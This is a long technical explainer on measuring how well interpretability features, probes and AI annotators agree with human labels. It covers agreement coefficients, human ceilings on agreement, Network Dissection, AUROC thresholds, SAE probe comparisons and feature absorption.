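Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between ratings of the same input with the disagreement expected between ratings drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of input. It allows different numbers of ratings per input, and it can count ratings of 0 and 3 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3. For two raters giving yes/no labels to many inputs, alpha is nearly the same as kappa when both raters answer yes at the same rate.

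Both coefficients use the input as the unit, and the pooling problem can affect either one. Alpha's expected disagreement includes comparisons between complaints and enquiries, so alpha for the "refund" feature is also 0.36 when calculated over all messages.

A feature added to a panel of people needs its own comparison with them, because a single coefficient for the whole group can be well above zero even when the feature matches the people only by chance. Five people and a feature make 15 pairs, only five of which involve the feature. If the people always agree with one another and call half the messages angry, while the feature fires on a random half, alpha is still 0.67.

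When annotators highlight phrases, each decides where a unit of text begins and ends. In "I'm so angry I could scream", one may mark "so angry" and another "so angry I could scream". Krippendorff developed versions of alpha for this task, which he called unitising. They measure disagreement by the length of the stretches where the annotators' marks differ, then compare it with the disagreement expected if the marks were placed by chance. Overlapping phrases therefore count as partial agreement.

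The choice of unit can decide a feature's result. A feature that fires only on "angry" matches one of the five words in the longer highlight, so its word-level recall is 20%. At the message level, the same feature correctly detects the anger. Both measures are valid, but the word-level figure is low because of a boundary that even the two annotators did not agree on.

### Scores and averages of scores

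The intraclass correlation (ICC) works with numbers, such as ratings of intensity from 0 to 3, and needs no threshold. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between inputs:

ICC for a single rater = V(inputs) / [V(inputs) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters scoring consistently higher than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out the main forms of the ICC in 1979. They distinguished studies where each input has its own set of raters, where one sample of raters scores every input, and where the raters are the only ones of interest. Each design has one ICC for a single rater and another for the average of several.

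Leaving V(raters) out of the formula gives a measure of consistency instead of agreement. Suppose one person scores three messages 0, 1 and 2 for anger and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. Their ICC for consistency is 1, but their ICC for agreement is 0.67 because the second person always scores one point higher. Activations have no natural relation to a human scale, so an ICC for agreement means little until a researcher has converted them to that scale. The ICC for consistency also assumes that raters' scores have about the same spread, so an ordinary correlation is safer for raw activations. A constant offset still matters when somebody applies a threshold, because it changes which messages count as angry.

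The ICC also depends on which inputs are in the study. If the true differences in anger among complaints have a variance of 0.2 and the error has a variance of 0.8, a single rater's reliability is 0.2. If including other kinds of mail adds a variance of 1.0 between categories, reliability rises to 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, even though the raters are no better at telling one complaint from another.

Averaging over raters has a similar effect. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of *k* raters:

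*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single ratings have a reliability of *r* = 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of ten raters a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. Averaging reduces errors that are unrelated across raters, but a bias that all the raters share stays in the mean.

The coefficient of 0.81 is the expected correlation between the mean of these ten raters and the mean of ten others of the same kind, but two individual raters correlate at only 0.30. If five out of every ten people call a sarcastic message angry, each group of ten gives the same average of 0.5, even though 25 of the 45 pairs of raters within the group disagree about the message.

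Correlating a feature with averaged ratings can therefore make the feature seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other. A feature that captured exactly what the raters have in common would correlate at √0.81 = 0.90 with the mean of the ten raters, but at √0.30 = 0.55 with any one of them. The 0.90 is not comparable to the 0.30 correlation between two individual raters, because it is measured against an average rather than one person. A fair comparison uses the same kind of target for both, for example by correlating the feature and each rater in turn with the mean of the other raters.

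### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a decision rule. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents it for language models that label data, but the test requires only one label per input from the model, so a feature with a threshold can take the model's place. At least three people label a sample of inputs, and Calderon et al. suggest using 50 to 100.

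The procedure leaves out one person at a time. On each input, the model and that person each get a score equal to the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. If the feature fires on a message that the other two people called angry and the person left out called "not angry", the feature wins on that message. A tie counts as a win for both. The researcher then tests whether the model's win rate is at least the person's win rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if, after a correction for running several tests, it succeeds against at least half of the people.

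Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. A model could pass on a whole dataset but still fail on parts of it. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a dataset of skin lesions, but when each property was tested separately, the models passed on colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

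The basic version can pass a useless feature when the concept is rare. Suppose each person applies a label to 2% of inputs and the feature never fires. The feature and the person then tie on the 98% of inputs where they give the same answer. The person can do better than the feature on at most 2% of inputs, well below even the smallest allowance of 0.1, so the feature passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, and anyone testing a sparse feature would need that or a sample with many more positive cases.

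The test also requires the same people to label the whole sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of inputs and a panel of three human labels for each, then creates a mixed panel by replacing one of the three with the model's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement, 1 − α, is reliably no more than 10% above the human panel's.

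Because alpha corrects for chance, this version is better at rejecting a feature that never fires. If three people have an alpha of 0.50 on a concept with a base rate of 2%, replacing one of them with that feature lowers alpha to about 0.24, which is below the 0.45 that the rule allows.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one type of prompt, but no model passed on a dataset about loneliness where people had an alpha of 0.90. One image dataset had independent correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

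A pass means the model does about as well as a typical member of the panel, which may not be very well. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy rater with another changes little. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. They also found that a model that followed the majority group of annotators usually passed, even if a smaller group saw the inputs differently. Since both tests pool all inputs, differences between categories can help a model pass. Running the test separately within each category would prevent this, but Omar and colleagues found that one test often needs around 100 inputs, and more for yes/no labels.

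A failed test does not show whether a model rates erratically or rates steadily but differently from people. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separate the two by repeating the ratings after small changes to the prompt, such as typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and fitting a statistical model that estimates each input's quality apart from the rater's habits. They compare a model with people only if its ratings are stable. Checking stability first would also suit features, because a feature that stops firing when a text gains a line break has a different fault from one that reliably fires on the wrong concept.

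### Uncertainty when inputs come in clusters

Coefficients for rare concepts are much less certain than you would expect from the number of inputs. In the example of 1,000 tokens, positive agreement of 0.50 depends on only the 30 tokens that people labelled or the feature fired on. Even if all the tokens were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Tokens from the same message are not independent, and neither are photographs of the same species. If a feature misreads one sarcastic message, it may be wrong on many of its tokens. For an average such as raw agreement, clustering multiplies the variance by about

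1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of inputs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 20 messages of 50 tokens each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 1,000 tokens then carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.4 times as large as the simple formula gives.

No such simple factor exists for kappa or alpha, but a bootstrap can estimate their uncertainty. The researcher draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the coefficient, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results as the measure of uncertainty. What to draw depends on the claim. If the claim covers only complaints and enquiries, those two categories stay fixed and the researcher resamples messages within each. If the claim is about bird species in general but was tested on 30 species, those species are a sample,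 so the researcher should draw whole species. With only a few clusters, the bootstrap is unreliable and tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The standard form of AltRA-Test draws single inputs, so it would also need to draw clusters if the inputs were grouped.

Standard formulas can fail even without clusters. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the commonly used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. The annotators are usually a sample too, but Gwet points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) that earlier variance formulas accounted only for the choice of inputs. An interval computed that way describes how well a feature agrees with the particular people who labelled the data. To generalize to other annotators, a researcher has to resample the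 annotators too, and with only three, the result will be very uncertain however many inputs they labelled.

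## How far people agree on single inputs

Annotators disagree with one another, so a feature's agreement with people means little without a measure of how much people agree with each other on the same inputs. This agreement between people, called the human ceiling, depends on the concept, the set of labels and how many borderline cases the inputs include.

### Bookends and furniture

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 item-category pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether each item belonged to the category. The students judged all the pairs again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10.

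The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, on highly typical items (a chair is furniture) and on unrelated ones (a cucumber is not furniture). On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their minds. In one category, at most 5% of answers went against the majority on five items rated above 8.5 for typicality, but 47% did on an item rated 6.9. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports changes of mind of up to 22% on borderline items.

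When 47% of answers go against the majority, two people picked at random disagree about half the time. If the students had answered such items by tossing a coin, they would also have contradicted themselves half the time. They contradicted themselves much less often, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the data and found that the chance of people saying "yes, this item belongs to the category" rose with the item's typicality along a threshold curve, with some systematic deviations. The human ceiling on agreement therefore depends on which items are tested. People would agree nearly perfectly on whether chairs and cucumbers are furniture, but less on bookends, rugs and lamps.

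### Images with many votes

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to create a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Participants sorted the images into ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck, and each image received between 47 and 63 judgements. The researchers chose these images partly for their low resolution (32 by 32 pixels), because people make so few mistakes on sharp pictures of distinct objects that disagreement would be hard to measure.

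People mostly agreed even on these images. *Scaling and Disagreements* reports an observed agreement of 0.92. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image an uncertainty score, which is near 0 when almost all votes go to the official class. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1.

Facial expressions are harder to agree on. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked ten crowd workers to choose one of eight emotions for each of about 35,000 face images, a set now called FER+. They had first tried stopping as soon as two workers agreed, but the labels were not good enough. On a sample of 10,000 images, the majority among three workers matched the majority among all ten only 46% of the time. The figure was about 67% with five workers and above 80% with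 seven. A feature tested against three annotators per face could therefore seem wrong on many faces only because of who labeled them. Even with ten workers, a close vote might go differently with another ten.

### United or divided

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) used both datasets to test whether image classifiers disagree with one another on the same images that people do. They trained eight classifiers and recorded, for each test image, whether the people were unanimous and whether the classifiers were.

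| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| People and models both unanimous | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| People and models both divided | 38.5% | 13.9% |
| People divided, models unanimous | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| People unanimous, models divided | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| **Matching status (first two rows)** | **61.3%** | **47.0%** |

The last row counts an image as a match when people and models were both unanimous or both divided, even if they chose different labels. A face that all the people called sad and all the models called neutral would therefore match, while an image that fifty people and all eight models called "cat" would not if one more person said "dog". On CIFAR-10H, 5,044 images count as mismatches because the models were unanimous and people were divided, yet the models were right on all but 8 of them. On FER+, both sides were divided on 1,376 images, which all count as matches, but most of the models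 missed the correct emotion on 497 of them.

Unanimity is also harder to reach among about 51 people than among ten. If every person had a 2% chance of a stray click on every image, 51 people would be unanimous on only 36% of images, almost exactly the share in CIFAR-10H, while ten people would be unanimous on 82%. But pairs of people would then agree 96% of the time, and the actual figure is 92%. Stray clicks at that rate therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and some images must divide people much more than others.

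The limits derived earlier for matching rates also apply here. On CIFAR-10H, people were unanimous on 35.7% of images and models on 83.5%, so at most 52% of images could have the same status, unanimous or not, for both groups. The observed rate was 47.0%, which is close to that limit but not far above the 40% expected by chance, and kappa is only about 0.11. On FER+, the limit is 72%, chance agreement is 47% and kappa is about 0.27.

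Singh and Pakrashi also compared graded measures, which do not count an image as disputed because of one stray vote. The spread of human votes on an image correlated with the uncertainty of single models at 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. When averaged by class, disagreement among the models followed the same order as disagreement among people. Both were highest for contempt, disgust and fear among the emotions, and for deer and cats among the objects. The models thus matched people fairly well on which classes are difficult, but less well on which images are. The weaker match on images is not surprising, because each training image had a single label, which gave no information about whether people disagreed on it.

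### Fewer labels, more agreement

People also agree more when they have fewer labels to choose from. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators that draw things a prompt mentions but does not ask for, such as a tiger when the prompt is "The coach is as fierce as a tiger." Annotators chose among four main labels: the tiger spoils the picture, appears by mistake but does no harm (on the team's banner, say), appears in an acceptable form, or is absent. The first two count as errors and the other two as correct, so the four labels can be reduced to two. An AI annotator, Claude Opus 5, labelled images in the same way.

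| Cohen's kappa | AI and people, four labels | Between people, four labels | AI and people, two-way | Between people, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Negation ("no horse") | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Thoughts and beliefs | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Figures of speech | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Objects hidden from view | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

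Merging the labels raises the AI annotator's kappa by 0.12 and the human kappa by 0.05, so the AI annotator comes closer to the ceiling. Merging resolves only disputes between labels in the same half of the two-way split. Two annotators gave incompatible labels to 588 images. In 245 of these, they agreed on whether there was an error but not on its form. In another 266, one saw an error and the other did not, so merging doesn't resolve the dispute. The higher kappa shows that the AI annotator can usually tell errors from correct images, but not that it can tell one kind of error from the other.

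With four labels, the AI annotator has nearly the same kappa on prompts about thoughts and beliefs (0.42) as on prompts about hidden objects (0.41). People reach only 0.47 with each other on thoughts and beliefs, so the AI annotator is close to the ceiling set by human agreement. On hidden objects people reach 0.75, so the shortfall there comes from the AI annotator.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI annotator, because Huang and colleagues tested it only on the 1,118 images for which the human annotators had settled on a label. The figures for agreement between people cover 2,688 images, including ones on which they disagreed. This difference may explain how the AI annotator can score above the human ceiling on some prompts.

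### Error, ambiguous inputs and vague concepts

People may give different labels to the same input for at least three reasons.

An annotator may make a mistake by clicking the wrong button or not reading the instructions. Barsoum and colleagues point out that crowd workers earn little and have more reason to finish quickly than to label well. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious image after every 20 trials and excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. Careful annotators can pass such checks and still make occasional mistakes.

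The input may be ambiguous because it contains too little information. A blurred animal in CIFAR-10H has one correct label, cat or dog, but the picture does not show which. *Scaling and Disagreements* attributes most of the disagreement in that dataset to such images. Short texts can be ambiguous in the same way. "Don't bother calling back" may be angry or considerate, depending on what came before.

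The concept may be vague, meaning that it picks out a category with no clearly defined boundary (Hampton, 2007, *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*). People know what bookends are, but looking at them more closely would not settle whether they are furniture. One prompt in the image-generation study described a woman wondering what her absent cat was doing, and the generator put a framed photograph of a cat on her counter. Both annotators could see the picture clearly, but one thought the photograph was a fitting way to show the cat, and the other thought the cat should not have appeared.

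People can disagree about what belongs to a category because they set different cut-offs or because they use different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 students in Leuven to judge 24 items in each of eight categories. If everyone judges sports by how strenuous they are but sets a different cut-off, some will accept only hiking and others both hiking and darts, but nobody will accept darts but not hiking. People who care more about rules and competition may accept darts and reject hiking. Verheyen and Storms fitted a statistical model to find groups of people who rank the items differently. Different cut-offs were enough to explain the answers for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but fish, insects, sports, tools and sciences required two or three groups with different criteria. The two groups for sports were almost equal in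 size, and their rankings still correlated at 0.91, so they differed on a few items such as darts and hiking and agreed on most others.

### What repeated labels can tell apart

When only one person labels each input, as in some bird datasets, a mismatch between label and feature could come from any of these causes or from a fault in the feature. A second label can reveal that people disagree, and many labels show whether the disagreement is one stray vote or an even split. But a count of 30 yes votes out of 50 doesn't show whether the picture is blurred or the category is vague.

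Asking the same people again helps to separate one-off mistakes and guesses from settled differences of opinion. The test is imperfect because someone who misread the instructions may make the same mistake twice, and someone with a clear view of a vague concept may still give inconsistent answers on borderline cases. If a sharper picture or a longer extract of text ends the disagreement, the input was probably ambiguous, but more detail may not help if the concept itself is vague.

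Votes on other images can also help show whether minority votes are random clicks. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on either each image's own distribution of votes or a distribution shared by its whole class, then tested how well the networks predicted human votes on new images. For one architecture, VGG, the prediction loss was 0.34 with the image's own votes and 0.42 with the shared ones. The lower loss suggests that minority votes are not just random, since networks could learn little from which images attracted random clicks. The minority may still be wrong, because many people can misread a blurred image in the same way.

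Another method is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by how one sentence bears on the truth of the other, and explained their choices. They then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. If the other annotators accept an explanation, the label is probably a legitimate reading, even if they chose differently themselves. The label is more likely to be a mistake if even the person who wrote the explanation later rejects it. Counting votes cannot separate legitimate readings from mistakes, because a label chosen by only one annotator may be either.

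### Two readings of a miss

When a feature for anger does not activate on a message that most people called angry, the feature may be inaccurate, or people may have no common standard for that message and so no settled answer to compare the feature with. Which explanation is right depends on how people voted.

Suppose a large panel is unanimous on 80 of 100 messages and splits 60 to 40 on the other 20. Feature A matches the panel on all 80 unanimous messages but matches the minority on ten of the divided ones. Feature B matches the majority on every divided message but is wrong on two of the unanimous ones.

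| | Agreement with the majority label | Expected agreement with one random person |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 90% | 90% |
| Feature B | 98% | 90% |
| Another random person (expected) | 92% | 90.4% |

Feature B makes the only two errors that everyone on the panel would recognise as errors, while 40% of the panel agrees with feature A on each of its ten misses. Judging by majority labels, as is usual, hides this difference and makes feature B look much better. Comparing overall agreement with the human ceiling does not reveal the difference either, because both features agree with a random person about as often as people agree with each other. (The ceiling is not a strict maximum, since a feature that always matched the majority label would agree with a random person 92% of the time.) Reporting results separately for clear and divided inputs would reveal the difference.

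The second reading explains a feature's errors only on inputs where people disagree. It does not explain why a "coffee" feature fires on "coffin", and people largely agree on most images in CIFAR-10H. Anyone who blames a feature's misses on a vague concept therefore needs labels from several people for those particular inputs. Feature A's record on the messages that divide people is not a success either, since a coin toss would do about as well. If an operator needs a decision on such messages, someone has to write a rule for them, and the feature can then be tested against that rule instead of the everyday concept.

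Even when an input has no right answer, a researcher can compare the feature's activation with the share of people who say yes. Estimating that share precisely takes many votes. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 51 votes, 15 with ten and 28 with three. A share near one half may also combine two groups with different criteria. Verheyen and Storms found such groups for sports. A feature that responds to physical effort might match one group on nearly every item and still appear to fail on darts and hiking when the groups' votes are pooled.

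## Comparing features and probes with labelled data

When single inputs have labels, researchers can compare a feature with them directly. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for image classifiers by recording where each feature fired on a labelled dataset and naming it after the label it matched best. Later work on language models has largely used the same method. How good the match looks depends on the score, the threshold and the unit of counting.

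### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues merged five image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. They studied convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. A unit in such a network has an activation at every position of a coarse grid over the image, so its activations form a map.

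1. Set a threshold for the unit that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all grid positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Overlay this region on the labelled region for each concept. Over all images with labels of the same kind (colours, say), add up the pixels that lie in both regions, and separately those that lie in at least one.
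4. Divide the first sum by the second to get the intersection over union (IoU), and name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04. In a two-by-two table of pixels, IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), so it converts directly to the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. If the unit's active regions and the labelled regions have the same total area, less than 8% of each overlaps the other.

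The match on a single image can be lower still, because the IoU is a ratio of two totals taken over all the images. Suppose 100 photographs each show a lamp that fills 1,000 pixels. One unit marks the lamp exactly in five photographs and marks nothing in the other 95. Its IoU is 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05, which is high enough to count as a lamp detector. Another unit marks 1,000 pixels in every photograph, 80 on the lamp and 920 elsewhere. Its IoU is 80 / 1,920 = 0.042, so it also counts. The two scores are nearly the same, even though only the first unit is reliable when it fires.

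The fixed firing rate partly explains why the cut-off is so low. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels and a concept fills 5% of them, the unit can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.1.

The cut-off matters less for comparing whole networks, which was the purpose of the study. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. They also showed that matches above 0.04 are not just chance. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, which mixes the units into new directions without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The original units therefore match human concepts much more often than arbitrary directions do, but this finding is about the layer as a whole and does not establish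 that "lamp detector" accurately describes any one unit.

To check the names given to units, raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most strongly activating patches and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple visual patterns. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable. Because the raters saw only the strongest activations, their answers don't measure recall.

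### Rankings and thresholds

Studies of probes usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random input with the label gets a higher score than a random input without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every input with the label scores higher than every input without it.

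The ten messages from the beginning give 25 pairs of one angry and one calm message. The feature's activation is higher on the angry message in 14 pairs and tied in six. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 17/25, or 0.68. Raising the threshold for counting the feature as firing from 0 to 2.0 lowers its recall from 60% to 40% but doesn't change its AUROC.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most positive inputs at the threshold used. If it gives every angry message a score of 0.4 and every calm one 0.1, its AUROC is 1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it labels no message as angry, so its recall is 0. Lowering the threshold would fix this example, but it usually also adds false positives, and there can be many of these when the concept is rare.

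Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are angry and a probe has an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores of angry and calm messages follow bell curves of the same width, the operator can choose between results like these.

| Threshold | Angry messages found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 100 | about 1,470 | 6% |
| Medium | 50 of 100 | about 100 | 34% |
| High | 22 of 100 | about 10 | 69% |

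An operator who can review only a few dozen alarms has to choose the high threshold, where a probe with an excellent AUROC misses 78% of the angry messages. Readers can see this problem if a report gives the base rate along with recall and precision at the threshold in use.

AUROC has the same pooling problem as kappa. The "refund" feature has an AUROC of 0.68 on complaints and enquiries combined, but 0.5 on each separately.

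### SAE latents and ordinary probes

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE latents with simpler detectors on two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that included it and some that used a related word in another sense. Gemma wrote further texts without the concept. No person labelled these texts, so the scores measure agreement with the instructions given to a language model.

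| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The difference-in-means detector, one of the simplest, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It then scores a new text by how far the text's activations extend in the resulting direction.

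The table gives two scores for the SAE. The lower one, in the last row, uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. For the higher one, Wu and colleagues searched all the latents for the one that best separated 144 labelled training texts. This closes about nine tenths of the gap between the lower score and the best method's, so much of the poor result comes from the descriptions, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. There is often a latent that detects the concept fairly well, but it may not be the one whose description matches.

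The classifier based on word counts does almost as well as the better SAE latent. It has no access to the model's activations, so the words in a text must often be enough to identify the concept. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a detector has captured anything beyond typical words. Wu and colleagues also compared F1 scores after adding 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% were positive. The ranking of the methods changed little. Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised F1, which an operator without labels could not do.

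In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 existing datasets with yes/no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained classifiers, called SAE probes, on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. To test whether these probes improve on existing methods, they simulated a researcher choosing whichever of five standard methods had the best AUROC on validation data. When SAE probes were added to the options, the researcher picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC on new test data fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement when labels were scarce, unbalanced or noisy.

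An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may be because the SAE probes were compared with weak alternatives. When their SAE probes could use every token of a text and the other probes only the last one, SAE probes outperformed the others on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the other probes could also use every token.

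Some features in the study also match the labels for the wrong reason. One latent separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often end in a full stop. Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The English test alone could not distinguish a feature for living rooms from one for the English phrase.

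Sometimes the labels are wrong. A latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammaticality judgements. Kantamneni and colleagues examined sentences that the latent flagged but that were labelled grammatical, and many did look ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than classifiers trained on the dataset's labels did. This makes sense, since a classifier can learn to copy mistakes in its training labels, whereas SAE training uses no labels. But an ordinary probe also found the suspicious sentences, and the corrected labels came from language models, not people.

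Since 2025, some of the case against SAE latents has weakened, though for steering more than for detection. Steering means changing a feature's activation to alter what the model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named latents by comparing them with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent counted as firing on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the tokens, and the analysis picked the share, between 5% and 95%, that gave the best match. Their score was a calibrated F1:

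calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *w* × FP + FN)

The weight *w* scales the number of false positives to what it would be if every tag had a base rate of 0.1%. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10. This lets common and rare tags be compared fairly, and it favours latents with high precision. On AxBench, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 almost as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but less well than a written prompt. Human labels can therefore help find useful latents, but this result doesn't show that the latents fire on every post with the tag.

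### Feature absorption

A latent may have high precision for a concept and still miss certain inputs every time. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied such misses using the first letter of a word, a concept that leaves no room for disagreement. They prompted Gemma 2 with two words and their first letters, followed by a third word, and recorded the activations on the third word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent closest to it in direction.

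No SAE matched the probes. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

One of these latents seems to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. A second latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first latent's, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstructed activations.

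To test whether the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, and the model's preference for the letter S dropped sharply. After they removed the S probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carries the information that the word starts with S, which they call absorption.

The cause is the sparsity penalty in SAE training. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the two facts has to activate both on that word. It can save one activation by building "starts with S" into the "short" latent. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On the word "short", the "starts with S" latent has activation 1 − δ, and the "short" latent has activation 1 but also supplies δ units of "starts with S". The total is always 1, so the SAE rebuilds the activations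 perfectly whatever the value of δ. If *c* is the share of inputs on which both facts hold and *s* the share on which only the general one does, the average penalty is

*c* × (2 − δ) + *s*

which is lowest at δ = 1. Training can thus reduce the penalty without making the reconstruction any worse.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which a general feature appeared on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers the penalty for these two features from 0.30 to 0.25. It also lowers the general latent's recall from 100% to 80%, because the latent no longer fires on the 5% of inputs that have both features. The trained SAE learned this pattern. When the two features occurred independently, it recovered both without error.

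Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent activated at 1.00 on inputs with that feature alone but at only 0.22 when the specific feature was present at full strength too. If the general feature was somewhat weaker, the latent did not fire. Whether partial absorption counts as a miss depends on the threshold.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first collect all the latents that together represent a letter. They include them all because a concept may be split between latents, such as one for capital L and another for lower-case l, and this causes no misses if both are counted. They then look for misses, which are words that the probe gets right but on which none of these latents fire. A miss counts as absorption if one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest on the model's answer and points at least slightly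 in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of misses that count as absorption divided by the number of words that the probe gets right.

If the probe recognises 1,000 S-words, of which the S latents miss 150, and 60 of those misses pass the test, the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 misses may have different causes, or the test may be too strict to count them. Chanin and colleagues expect the rate to be an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. They chose the cut-offs by looking at examples. The test does not work in Gemma's later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token.

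Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma and others trained for the study on two other language models. The rate was higher in SAEs with fewer active latents per token and in those with more latents, so making an SAE larger does not solve the problem.

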